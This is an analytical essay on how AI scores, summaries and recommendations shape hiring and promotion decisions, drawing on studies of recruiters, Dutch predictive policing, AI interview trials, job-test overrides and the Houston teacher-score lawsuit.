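A recruiter may also rely on AI to understand the job. One recruiter for technical jobs pastes job descriptions into a chatbot, has it explain the technology in plain terms and uses it to write screening questions. She worries that she is "just reading from a prompter". She can truthfully tell a manager that a candidate answered the technical questions well, but her judgment of the answers may be much less reliable than the manager assumes.

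She had also seen other recruiters use AI to make a candidate's CV more presentable before sending it to the employer. The candidate then "doesn't present the same way" at the interview. This is one person's account of what others did, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. But where it happens, opening the CV no longer works as the usual safeguard, because the manager sees a version that AI has already polished.

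Recruiting teams pass rubrics the other way, to the people who interview and rate candidates. The director of recruitment whose team does little further work on its AI-built rubrics complained that the team had used one without reviewing it, and that one of the items didn't belong. It was neither the first item nor the last but "number, you know, seven", he said, so nobody noticed. His staff wondered whether they should have asked candidates about it.

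An unwanted rubric item may not change who gets the job. If every interviewer gives every candidate three out of five for item seven, the ranking stays the same. But an interviewer who has no answer to rate may fall back on her general impression, giving four to someone she liked and two to someone she didn't. The rubric counts that impression again under a heading that makes it look like a separate finding. Surati and colleagues say the mistake led to inappropriate rankings, but they don't report which candidates it affected or by how much.

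To get candid answers, the researchers asked participants to reconstruct their most recent hire rather than describe their habits in general, and worded some questions so that using AI would seem normal. Even so, three of the 22 withheld details because of company policy. Only 19 of the 560 people the researchers approached on LinkedIn took part (the other three came through personal contacts), and those who agreed may be unusually keen on AI or unusually worried about it. The study is good evidence that these handovers happen, but because the researchers didn't follow any files, it can't show how often they happen or whether any changed a hiring manager's choice.

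### Staff who interpret an algorithm for others

Researchers followed this kind of handover in the Dutch police for years. The police built a system that predicts where and when burglaries and similar crimes are likely. It divides the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres and the day into four-hour blocks, and colours the riskier squares on a map. Police managers left reading the maps to "intelligence officers", back-office staff whose earlier job had been to look things up in police databases.

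*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) draws on 31 months of observation to describe three roles that these officers took on in turn. They began as messengers, copying every prediction into a list that managers found too long to use. They then became interpreters, dropping predictions that looked wrong to them and adding details from other police records, such as possible suspects or the state of the locks in an area. They also tried to find out why the system had marked a particular square, but the developers could only tell them which variables it used, not which ones had mattered in that case.

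The officers eventually became curators, replacing the algorithm's predictions with their own judgements, which they based on past crime reports they could search and check. They gave managers their advice on a single slide without a source. Managers usually followed it, unaware that the officers had largely stopped using the algorithm.

*Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper on the same police force, describes how police officers received the advice at a briefing about a predicted rise in nuisance offences. An intelligence officer had searched the databases for someone who might be responsible and added him to the slide by hand. Some police officers at the briefing knew of the man and objected that he was a much more serious criminal. Their commander ended the discussion by saying that the information came from the intelligence department,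 so there would "surely be a reasonable link".

On another occasion, the system marked two familiar trouble spots and two new ones for burglary. Two intelligence officers forwarded only the new ones, because they thought their colleagues on patrol would get bored with the same places. The patrols could not tell that boredom had influenced the choice. One patrol officer who had heard how many variables the system used said it "must really be a monster!", and several came to regard the recommendations as more objective than the views of local officers, who they thought might have their own agendas.

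The police officers gave human choices extra weight because they thought an algorithm had made them. A hiring manager who trusts her recruiter may instead give an algorithm's output extra weight because she thinks it is the recruiter's judgment. Which mistake is more likely will depend on whether the manager trusts the recruiter or the system more. In a company that prides itself on data-driven hiring, a recruiter could get a hunch accepted more easily by presenting it as the system's recommendation.

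The case also shows real authority moving to the people in the middle. The intelligence officers had no right to decide where patrols went, but they chose what the managers saw, and the managers usually agreed. Recruiters have always had some of this power, and an output that only they can see or understand could add to it. They may also have their own reasons for what they pass on. An agency recruiter under pressure to fill jobs has more at stake in a flattering description of a candidate than an intelligence officer had in a map.

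The comparison has limits. The police managers wanted as little explanation as possible and worked in a strict hierarchy, with the system's developers in a different building. Hiring managers have a motive to question what they are told, because they have to work with the person they choose, and an opportunity to do so, because they usually meet the finalists. Police managers could rarely learn whether a burglary would have happened without a patrol. Most of the observation took place in one city, and the researchers didn't measure whether the officers' advice was better or worse than the predictions it replaced. If the officers were right to distrust the system, the managers may have been better off with the officers' advice, even though they were mistaken about its source.

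### Counting one CV three times

A file may reach the hiring manager with a high match score, a favourable summary and an enthusiastic note from the recruiter. These look like three reasons to hire the candidate but amount to only one if the software wrote the summary from the same CV that it scored and the recruiter wrote her note from the summary.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 applicants would do the job well, and that the software gives high scores to 60% of those 20 and to 20% of the other 80. A high score is then three times as likely for a suitable applicant as for an unsuitable one, a figure statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Since 12 suitable and 16 unsuitable applicants get high scores, a high scorer has a 12 in 28, or 43%, chance of being suitable.

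The same result comes from working in odds, which makes it easier to add more evidence. A 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives 0.75, and dividing 0.75 by 1.75 turns the odds back into 43%. If the summary and the note were independent of the score and equally informative, the manager could multiply by 3 again for each of them:

| What the manager counts | Odds | Chance that the candidate is suitable |
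|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | 20% |
| Score | 0.75 | 43% |
| Score and summary | 2.25 | 69% |
| Score, summary and recruiter's note | 6.75 | 87% |

But if the summary and the note only repeat what earned the score, all 28 high scorers will have good summaries and good notes, and 16 of them will still be unsuitable. A manager who counts all three as separate evidence would expect to be wrong about one such candidate in eight, but would be wrong about more than half.

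Counting the same evidence three times can change who is chosen even when every finalist's file has the same three entries, because one candidate's strengths may appear in only one place. Suppose another applicant has an unremarkable CV, which leaves her chance at 20%, but does well enough in a work sample to justify a likelihood ratio of 5. Her odds rise to 1.25, a chance of 56%. The first candidate's chance is only 43%, but a manager who has counted his CV three times will put it at 87% and choose him.

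Managers don't multiply odds, and Surati and colleagues didn't ask how they combine the information in a file. The example therefore shows how large the mistake is for someone who treats the three entries as fully independent. Many managers will realise that the entries partly overlap, so their mistake will be smaller.

The recruiter's note is also more useful if she did some checking herself. If she read the original CV, she might catch a job title that the parser had missed, though an exaggeration could mislead both her and the software. If she rang the candidate and learned something that was twice as likely to be true of a suitable person as of an unsuitable one, the chance that the candidate was suitable would rise from 43% to 60%. Small employers sometimes collect this kind of evidence routinely. A chief executive told Surati and colleagues that she had been reluctant to hire one applicant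 because a member of her team already knew the woman. ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant, who then did very well in take-home assessments, and those results persuaded the chief executive to hire her. The assessments gave the chief executive evidence beyond the CV, and she knew where it had come from. A hiring manager who reads "strong technical skills" in a recruiter's note can't tell whether the candidate demonstrated them in a test or listed them on her CV.

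## Making the final hiring decision

A hiring manager with five finalists can hire one of them, ask for more candidates or leave the job open. The match score seldom helps her choose among the finalists, because it has usually helped select them and their scores tend to be similar. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In one, 34,493 applicants for a junior software job were split into two groups, each with 35 places in the final interviews. More than 35 applicants in each group had a perfect match score, so every place could have gone to someone with the same score.

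The manager therefore has to choose on some other basis, such as an interview, a work sample or someone's recommendation. How much of the decision is hers depends on which of these she examines herself.

### Who has the information

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) describes a model in which a boss has the right to decide and a subordinate makes proposals. Each can try to find out how good the options are, but may fail. If the boss finds out, she picks the option she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice could be disastrous and their interests overlap enough to make his favourite acceptable to her. If neither finds out, they do nothing.

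If a boss has a chance *E* of knowing enough to decide and a subordinate has a chance *e*, the boss has real authority in a share *E* of decisions and the subordinate in (1 − *E*) × *e*. For example, a hiring manager might study the source evidence in one file in ten and otherwise accept the recruiter's recommendation. If the recruiter always knows enough to make a recommendation, the manager has real authority in about a tenth of decisions and the recruiter in about nine-tenths, although the manager signs off on all of them.

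A hiring manager's override rate can be much lower than the share of decisions over which she has real authority. Suppose she studies one in ten files and accepts the recruiter's recommendation on the rest. Reading only the recruiter's summary doesn't count as studying a file. If she agrees with the recruiter on seven of every ten files she studies, she overrides only 3% of all recommendations. She still has real authority over those seven, because she would have rejected a recommendation she thought was wrong. Which files she studies also matters. If she picks the close calls and the rest are obvious, most of the rest would have ended the same way whoever decided.

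Studying every file would take time and, if Aghion and Tirole's model is right, would also give the recruiter less reason to do careful work, because she gets her way less often when the manager reopens every question. If the manager studies half the files instead of a tenth, the share of decisions that the recruiter's research can settle falls from 90% to 50%. Aghion and Tirole also expect subordinates to gain real authority when the boss is overloaded or the decision is urgent, and hiring managers often face both conditions.

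The model assumes that whoever makes the proposal has learned something about the options, which is not true of a recruiter who only reworded a score. A manager who defers to that recruiter is relying on the software's score, and nobody has assessed the candidate. Real authority then lies with whoever chose the criteria and the cut-off, perhaps months earlier and for a slightly different job.

### When to follow a recommendation

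Suppose an AI system recommends one of two finalists and the manager prefers the other. In the past, the system picked the better candidate 65% of the time and the manager did so 55% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated. Across all decisions, the manager is right and the system wrong in 0.55 × 0.35, or 19%, of cases. The reverse happens in 0.45 × 0.65, or 29%. When they disagree, she is therefore right only 40% of the time and should follow the recommendation. If she picked the better candidate 75% of the time, she would be right in 62% of disagreements and should override it.

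These averages stop applying when she knows something specific about the file. For example, if the parser left out the candidate's last job, she can't use the 65% figure to judge this recommendation.

Few managers know either percentage, because an employer can see how the person it hired performed, but not how the rejected finalists would have performed. Researchers have the same problem, so most measure something other than job performance.

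### Finalists chosen with an AI interview report

Aka and colleagues tested whether recruiters choose better finalists when they have a report from an AI-led interview. The AI interviews each candidate for 30 to 40 minutes, sets a short coding task for technical jobs and rates each skill on a four-point scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". *Better Together* is an earlier version of their paper.

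In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned them either to recruiters who saw only the CV and match score or to recruiters who also saw the report. The hiring manager then interviewed 140 finalists without seeing any reports or knowing which group each person came from. Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others. The gap was 17.5 percentage points, or 20.4 excluding people who missed their interviews. With so few finalists, the true gap could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 points. Each recruiter also worked with only one group, so differences in recruiters' skill could explain some of the gap.

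The second experiment used the 34,493 applicants for the junior software job. The researchers randomly chose 25,536 of them to invite to an AI interview, and about a quarter of those completed it. Of the 35 finalists from this group, 19 passed, compared with 12 of the 35 from the group without AI interviews. The gap was 20 percentage points, but randomly shuffling the group labels produced a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. Adjusting for the candidates' characteristics raised the estimated gap to 26 points and lowered the 15% to 3%.

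The outcome in both experiments is a manager's verdict after an interview, which does not directly measure job performance. Someone who does well in one technical interview may simply be good at technical interviews. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1, the company that makes the interviewing software.

The recruiters seldom opened the link to the video and transcript, so they mostly took the skill ratings on trust. In a basic check of the ratings, an independent developer reviewed 60 of the interviews and agreed with the AI in 173 of 180 judgements about whether a candidate had shown any ability in a skill. In the other seven, the AI had found some ability and the developer had found none.

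None of this shows that the hiring manager should follow the report too. In the first experiment, she passed only about 54% of the finalists whom the AI had rated at least "Mid-level" on every skill (this figure excludes the few with the highest match score). If she had relied on those ratings alone, she would have hired many people she rejected after meeting them, and we can't tell from the experiment whether she was right to reject them.

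The report also seems to add less for senior jobs. The researchers used past records of candidates who had reached a final interview to measure how often a statistical model ranked someone who passed above someone who failed. Random ranking would do so 50% of the time. Adding the AI ratings raised the model's rate from 62% to 79% for junior jobs and from 78% to 86% for all others. Some recruiters may have told managers what was in the report, which would make it look more predictive than it was.

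### AI and recruiters scoring the same interviews

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human judgement more directly. They advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States, and 1,019 applicants recorded answers to five set questions. A widely used commercial tool scored the transcripts. Four professional recruiters, hired for the study, scored the recordings on the same criteria, at least one per interview. About a year later, the researchers looked the applicants up on LinkedIn.

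The table shows how many percentage points more likely each outcome was for an applicant whose score was one standard deviation higher. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average applicant and one who scores higher than five out of six applicants.

| Outcome on LinkedIn | AI score | Recruiter's score |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| Had found work, among those unemployed when they applied | 7.9 | 1.2 |
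| Had a senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 |

In a model that included both scores, the AI's advantage was clear for senior titles but only marginally significant for the other two outcomes. The AI score by itself explained about 2% of the variation in who had a new job. Such small differences can be useful to an employer that hires thousands of people, but they are a poor basis for telling a manager that she has picked the wrong finalist.

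These outcomes measure success in finding work, and nobody observed how the applicants performed in their jobs. Interview skill helps people get jobs even if it doesn't make them better at the work. An applicant who scored well in the study might also have been hired elsewhere partly because the same tool scored her well again, since more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies were using the interview platform at the time. The LinkedIn data can't be used to distinguish this effect from her being a better candidate.

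The study also suggests why the recruiters' scores were less predictive. Their ratings of the second to fifth answers closely followed their rating of the first, with correlations above 0.80, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. Adding the later ratings barely improved the predictions. The recruiters' scores also drifted over the day, and their late scores were less predictive.

But the four recruiters earned a fixed wage, never met the applicants and were not choosing a colleague, so a manager with more at stake might do better. The AI's judgement also came partly from people, because its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three experts. Its advantage may come largely from pooling many people's opinions instead of relying on one person's.

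Men made up 63% of the quarter of candidates that recruiters scored highest, and 48% of the quarter that the AI scored highest. The AI's scores predicted the LinkedIn outcomes about equally well for men and women.

Both this study and Aka's can assess only the people who completed an interview. In Avery's, 40% of those invited to record their answers did so, whereas 68% of those invited to a live online interview attended. Graduates dropped out at about the same rate as everyone else. An employer could therefore assess each remaining candidate better and still have a worse set of finalists to choose from.

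### The voice-interview trial

The largest of these trials covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. After each interview, the applicant took a test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter then reviewed the interview and the test results and decided whether the applicant was good enough to receive an offer.

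Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants assigned to the AI and 8.70% of those assigned to a person. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month.

An offer reflects only the recruiter's opinion. Starting the job and staying are better signs that the hire worked out, though a month is a short time to judge by in most jobs. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), adds that the people hired were no less productive. None of the other AI interview studies comes as close to measuring job performance. The finding suggests that the extra hires were about as good as the others, not that they were better.

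The trial is good evidence for letting software collect information in this kind of hiring. The same recruiters made the decisions in every group, so the trial did not test letting software decide. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* therefore classifies the voice agent as carrying out a limited task, without authority over the employment decision.

Although nobody gave the language test a new formal role, the change of interviewer increased its influence on the decision. The recruiters gave more weight to the test and less to the interview than they did with applicants they had interviewed themselves, perhaps because they trusted a conversation less when they had not taken part in it.

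According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, the recruiters in the trial took about twice as long to review notes from AI interviews as notes from human-led ones. An employer that cut this review time to save money would be using a different process from the one in the trial.

### Recruiters who overruled a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines what happened when people went against a score at 15 firms hiring for similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test that labelled each applicant green, yellow or red, from best to worst. They encouraged staff to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they preferred. The paper calls these staff "managers", but they were HR recruiters who seldom supervised the people they hired.

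After a site introduced the test, its new hires stayed about 25% longer. Turnover was a serious cost for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

The researchers then compared recruiters who often overruled the test with those who seldom did. For each person a recruiter hired, they counted one override for every better-coloured applicant left unhired, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose four green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one of each colour. She has made three overrides, because she hired a yellow while three greens remained unhired. The maximum is eight, since hiring both yellows would have counted as four overrides each. Her rate is therefore 3/8, or 37.5%. The average rate was 22%.

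A high rate of overriding the test could be a good or a bad sign. In the paper's model, a recruiter values each candidate at (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*, where *a* is the candidate's worth to the firm, *b* is anything else that appeals to the recruiter, and *k* is the weight the recruiter gives to *b*. If *k* is 0.5, a candidate with *a* = 6 and *b* = 2 is worth 4 to the recruiter, and one with *a* = 5 and *b* = 5 is worth 5, so she hires the candidate who is worse for the firm. Recruiters who have better information about *a* than the test provides will also override it often, but their hires should turn out better. How the hires turn out can therefore show which kind of override is more common.

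In these firms, recruiters with higher override rates made worse hires. When a recruiter's override rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) above average, their hires stayed 6% to 7% less time. This held when comparing recruiters at the same site with similar applicants.

Sometimes a firm hired an applicant whom a recruiter had passed over a month or more earlier, so the researchers could compare that applicant with the person hired first. Greens who had been passed over for a red stayed 14% longer than the red did, and yellows stayed 12% longer. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on.

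At the six firms that recorded output per hour, recruiters who overrode the test more did not hire more productive workers, so there is no sign that they were giving up some retention to get faster workers. Workers rated green also produced no more per hour than those rated red. The test helped firms find people who would stay, but an employer that cared mainly about output would have had little reason to follow it.

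The firms' records didn't include job offers, so some apparent overrides may have happened because every green applicant turned the job down. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, so refusals are unlikely to explain the whole result. The study also compared people who overrode more with people who overrode less, and didn't randomly restrict anyone's overrides. It doesn't show that every override was a mistake or that a ban would help. Hoffman and colleagues warn that limits could demoralise staff and waste the knowledge of those who have good reasons to override.

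### What the manager knows

Hoffman and colleagues say that their findings may not apply to skilled work, where a person's knowledge of the candidates may be more valuable. A hiring manager also has advantages over the recruiters in their study. She will supervise the new employee, so she finds out when she has made a mistake, and she knows things about the job that nobody put into the system.

Suppose a payroll manager advertises a job, and then her only experienced colleague resigns, leaving in March. The new hire will now need to run the payroll alone by then, and of the top two finalists, only the one ranked second has done that before. The score couldn't have taken the resignation into account, so its past accuracy is a weak argument against choosing the second-ranked finalist. It is a stronger argument if the manager prefers that finalist because she "seemed sharper", since interviewers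 often form such impressions and the recruiters in Avery's study did poorly with theirs.

A manager can't always put what she knows into words. For example, someone who has supervised 20 payroll clerks may recognise a careless one before she can explain how. The way to test her judgement is to check whether her earlier overrides of the AI's recommendations were right, but a manager who hires two people a year will never have made enough of them to tell.

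The hiring manager also has to judge the software. *After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) uses the term "meta-algorithmic judgment" in studying how recruiting managers at a large, multi-site company respond to these tools. It examines the diversity of hiring, while Hoffman's study examines tenure and output, so their findings don't conflict. Managers' choices after an algorithm has screened candidates could make a workforce more or less diverse without changing how long people stay.

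Hoffman's study is compatible with the voice-interview trial, although the study seems to favour less human discretion and the trial left recruiters with full discretion in every group. The trial changed how recruiters got their information. It did not test whether applying a fixed rule to the same interviews and test scores would have led to better hires.

### Having something to point to

If a new employee fails, a manager who passed over the finalist with the highest score has to explain her choice, whereas she could have pointed to the score if she had followed it. None of these studies tested whether this makes managers follow recommendations they privately doubt, though it is plausible.

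Hoffman and colleagues assume in their model that a firm can check a test score but can't check what a recruiter learned in an interview. This is plausible because the score is on file, while the firm has only the recruiter's word that an applicant seemed reliable.

Even a small amount of blame could lead a manager to follow a score she disagrees with. Suppose she thinks that the top-scoring finalist has a 50% chance of succeeding and another finalist has a 60% chance. A success is worth 1 to her. A failure is worth 0 if she followed the score and −*c* if she overrode it, where *c* is the blame she would receive. Following the score is then worth 0.5, and overriding it is worth 0.6 − 0.4*c*. If *c* is more than 0.25, she does better by hiring the finalist she thinks is less likely to succeed, and her employer would see only that her decision agreed with the score.

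The indirect evidence is mixed on whether managers follow recommendations to protect themselves. Avery and colleagues cite research in which people who rate others avoid extreme scores, partly to escape complaints, so fear of having to defend a judgement seems to affect the ratings people give. But Hoffman's recruiters often overrode the test, even though their employers could see the scores. Jabarian and Henkel cite studies in which judges, who have to answer for their decisions in public, frequently depart from AI recommendations. People also follow recommendations when they have nobody to answer to, as the online participants in Wilson's screening experiment did, so deference alone doesn't show that a manager was protecting herself.

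Managers can also cite a score in the written reasons for a decision that it did not influence. A manager who made up her mind during the interview may add the candidate's 82% match score afterwards because it looks objective. Someone reading the file would then think the score had influenced her choice.

An employer could test whether managers follow recommendations to avoid having to explain an override. It could randomly assign some managers to give written reasons only when they override a recommendation, and others to give them for every decision. If the first group made fewer overrides, having to explain them was probably the cause.

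## Deciding promotions

A manager reviewing an employee for promotion has usually supervised her for a year or more and seen much that nobody wrote down. The manager can therefore often tell when a summary is wrong, unlike a hiring manager reading about a stranger.

That knowledge may not reach the people who decide. In many large organisations a committee compares candidates from several teams, and its members have never worked with most of them. The employee's manager is then in much the same position as the recruiter in hiring, and uncertainty absorption can occur here too. She isn't neutral either, because she may want to reward someone loyal or keep someone she needs on her team.

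Unlike an applicant's file, which starts out empty, an employee's file contains years of ratings and reviews. Software can summarise all of them, including those that software drafted.

### From feedback to a decision

Employers differ, but a promotion that used AI wherever it could might go like this:

1. The employee writes a review of her own work, colleagues send comments, and the HR system adds figures such as cases closed.
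2. Software drafts a review from this material, and the manager edits it.
3. The manager chooses a rating, such as 4 out of 5.
4. The HR department or its software turns the ratings into a ranking or a readiness label, such as "ready now" or "ready in two years".
5. The committee reads a summary of each candidate and discusses them.
6. A senior executive approves the committee's choices.

AI may have shaped the file before the second step. The Business Times column *Go ahead, let AI write your performance review* cites a report that Disney encourages employees to prepare their annual reviews with AI and gives them sample prompts. If the employer's software then condenses those reviews, employees who used a chatbot could benefit from the preference for chatbot prose that Xu and colleagues found in CV screening, though their experiments didn't include performance reviews. Managers in Singapore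 also struggle to see how much of the work they are appraising was done by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026), which draws on a study commissioned by the software vendor monday.com.

According to The Business Times, managers at Citi draft evaluations with AI, and Boston Consulting Group says its own tool has cut the time spent writing reviews by 40%. That figure doesn't show whether the tool affects ratings, which depends partly on whether managers choose a rating before or after they read the draft. A manager who reads a glowing draft and then picks a 4 may have anchored on the draft. If she had already settled on a 4 and asked for a review to support it, the draft didn't influence her rating. The finished file looks the same in both cases, so the committee may still read the draft as the evidence that led her to the rating.

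A readiness label removes more information. Suppose an employer marks anyone with a three-year average of at least 4 as "ready now". An employee rated 3, 4 and then 5 gets the same label as one rated 5, 4 and then 3, although the first is improving and the second is getting worse. Ratings also depend on who gives them, so a 4 from a strict manager may indicate better performance than a 5 from a generous one. Committees meet partly to correct for this, but they can do so only if a member knows how each manager rates.

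A promotion committee that considers 40 people in four hours has six minutes for each, enough to read a summary but not three years of comments. The employee's manager can correct a mistake in the summary if she is present and notices it.

### When last year's review becomes evidence

In this invented example, software drafts a payroll employee's review each year from her colleagues' comments and her earlier reviews.

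| Year | What colleagues wrote | Wording of the AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Slow to reply in March, but she was covering for two people" | "Should work on responsiveness" |
| 2 | "One query took her two days" | "Responsiveness remains a development area" |
| 3 | Nothing about slow replies | "Technically strong, with a recurring concern about responsiveness" |

The committee reads the third draft and decides she isn't ready. It believes she has had the same problem for three years, but the original evidence is one busy month and one slow reply. Checking the third draft against the earlier reviews wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the concern recurs in them. Someone would have to go back to what colleagues wrote to find it.

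The employee's manager could have corrected the second review while she still remembered what happened in March. A new manager in the third year would know about it only from the reviews.

A mistake in one rating can affect later ones too. Suppose the employee deserves a 4 every year but gets a 3 in the first year by mistake. If each later rating is halfway between the previous one and 4, she gets 3.5 and then 3.75. Her three-year average is 3.42, compared with 3.67 if the mistake had affected only one year.

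The loop predates AI, since managers have long reread old reviews. Software could strengthen it by reusing phrases from every past review with almost no effort. Software could also weaken the loop by returning to the original comments each time, if the employer has kept them and tells the software to use them. The example shows how the loop could work but doesn't establish how common it is.

In the rating example, the error shrinks because each year brings new evidence. It may not shrink if the label affects what evidence the employee can produce, since someone marked "not ready" may never get the project that would have shown she was ready.

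### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

*Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) contains an allegation of this kind. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, brought the complaint against the software company Intuit and the interview vendor HireVue on behalf of a Deaf, Indigenous woman it calls D.K. HR Dive reports that the ACLU's Colorado branch filed it on 19 March with the state's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission.

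According to the complaint, D.K. began answering customers' tax questions for Intuit in late 2019. One of her performance measures came from software that transcribed her calls and checked how closely she followed a script. The software failed to recognise some of her words because of her deaf accent, so it recorded departures from the script that she hadn't made. She and her manager worked this out, but her supervisors told her they couldn't make the measure more accurate. Although customers had praised her on the phone, Intuit moved her to text chat instead, so she could no longer show on calls that the measure was wrong.

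Her other scores were good enough to earn her a bonus every year, and in 2021 Intuit promoted her to a job supporting a team of about 400. The manager's knowledge evidently helped, but it didn't correct the score. The ACLU alleges that the low score may also have counted against her years later, but offers no direct evidence that anyone looked at it.

In 2024 D.K. applied for a promotion at Intuit after a manager on the hiring team encouraged her to. Most of the assessment was a HireVue video interview with about a dozen questions. She asked for captions typed by a person. Intuit told her to turn on HireVue's subtitles, but she couldn't find the option and relied on her browser's automatic captions. Intuit rejected her in August. In September she received an email advising her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

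Both companies have denied the allegations, and no ruling on them appears to be public. The complaint also does not establish how much authority any AI output had. The ACLU describes what HireVue's software can do, including scoring answers automatically, and infers from research on speech recognition that D.K. probably received a lower score. D.K. believed software had written her feedback because it had generic wording and a return address that suggested automation. But in an account published by the ACLU of Florida, she refers to "the people interpreting the HireVue results", which suggests she thought someone at Intuit had reviewed them.

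If her account is accurate, Intuit assessed an internal candidate much as it might assess a stranger. Her supervisors had watched her communicate with colleagues for three tax seasons and, she says, praised her for it. Their observations were much better evidence of how she communicates than a recorded interview with faulty captions. The complaint doesn't establish whether the people who rejected her knew of those observations.

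### Houston's teacher scores

Houston's school district did use several years of records, but in a form that its teachers couldn't check. Between 2011 and 2015 it rated many of them with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS that compares the growth in students' test scores with the state average. The score appeared alongside a supervisor's rating of the same teacher, as it might in a promotion file, although EVAAS was not modern AI and the dispute concerned dismissals rather than promotions.

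According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), SAS assigned the labels by dividing each teacher's score by its standard error, a measure of the score's uncertainty. A result below −2 meant "well below" average, and one from −2 up to −1 meant "below". Suppose one teacher's students fall 1 point short of average growth, with a standard error of 0.4, and another's fall 2 points short, with a standard error of 1.5. The first teacher's result is −2.5 and the second's is −1.3. The first gets the worse label, even though the second's students fell further behind, because the label depends on both the size of the shortfall and its certainty.

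Chance alone would also put some people in the bottom group. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a teacher whose true effect is exactly average has about a 2.3% chance of scoring below −2 in any year. If the errors are also unrelated from year to year, she has about a 9% chance of doing so at least once in four years.

A teacher who thought her score was wrong could do little about it. SAS kept its software secret, and the district admitted it didn't audit the scores. An expert for the teachers couldn't reproduce them, even with far more access than a teacher would have. The district also told teachers it couldn't recalculate a single score, because it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for everyone, and the rerun might change other teachers' reports.

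The district had made low scores a reason for not renewing contracts and set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It judged principals partly on whether the district met that goal. The district argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider, but the judge wrote that "it beggars belief" that a hearing officer could freely disregard it.

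He had good reason for doubt, although the district fell far short of its goal. Between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective left each year. The opinion doesn't give the rate for other teachers, so it's hard to tell how many left because of their scores. Letters to four teachers are more direct evidence because they cite low scores as part of the reason for dismissal.

The teachers also alleged that the district had supervisors align their classroom ratings with the scores. The district denied it, and the judge found the facts in dispute. If the teachers were right, the two ratings in each file were not fully independent, and a supervisor who had watched a good lesson could not use her rating to show that the score was wrong.

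The judge allowed one claim to proceed, which was that teachers had no meaningful way to verify the scores. He dismissed the others, including the claim that using the scores was irrational. The district later agreed not to fire teachers over scores they can't independently test or challenge, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers. The district had already stopped using the model in 2016. The lawsuit was one of more than a dozen that teachers' unions filed at about the same time (Education Week, 2017).

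### Renewing a teacher's contract

Researchers in the Netherlands used a similar decision to test automation bias. They asked people to decide whether to renew teachers' contracts and showed them a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The researchers found no evidence that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the human expert.

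The prediction may still have had authority, because an algorithm and an expert can both sway people. But it may have had less than the recommendations in Wilson's screening experiment, since these participants could see evidence against it.

In a second experiment, people were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers didn't find this pattern in a third experiment, which they ran with civil servants soon after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch benefits system. The second experiment's result is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's finding that people who dismissed the advice mostly resisted advice that was biased in the stereotypical direction. A committee can't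 assume that its members will be equally sceptical about every candidate.

### How much of the hiring evidence applies

Evidence about AI in promotions is much thinner than evidence about AI in hiring, and even basic figures on its use are hard to find. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms had evaluation tools, compared with an average of 35% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 11% in Japan. These tools set targets, reward or sanction performance, or maintain leaderboards. The survey did not ask about promotion, and the software does not necessarily use AI.

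Across all the tools, 60% of managers thought their decisions had improved. Among managers who used the tools, 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic. The OECD did not check these impressions against the managers' actual decisions.

Vendors' polls are weaker evidence. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* reports that 33% of 1,000 managers surveyed by Headway, an app company, had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, down from 41% in a similar survey a year earlier. The question covers both correcting a sentence and generating the whole review. The Global Recruiter's *Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (2026) covers research by HiBob, an HR software vendor, in which AI "informs" decisions such as pay rises, but "informs" could describe almost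 any use.

Some findings from hiring should still apply to promotions. A model that omits "I think" from an interview answer can also omit "but she was covering for two people" from a colleague's comment. The employee's manager is more likely than a hiring manager to notice the omission, because she saw the work being described. Most committee members didn't see it, so they will probably miss any omission that the manager misses.

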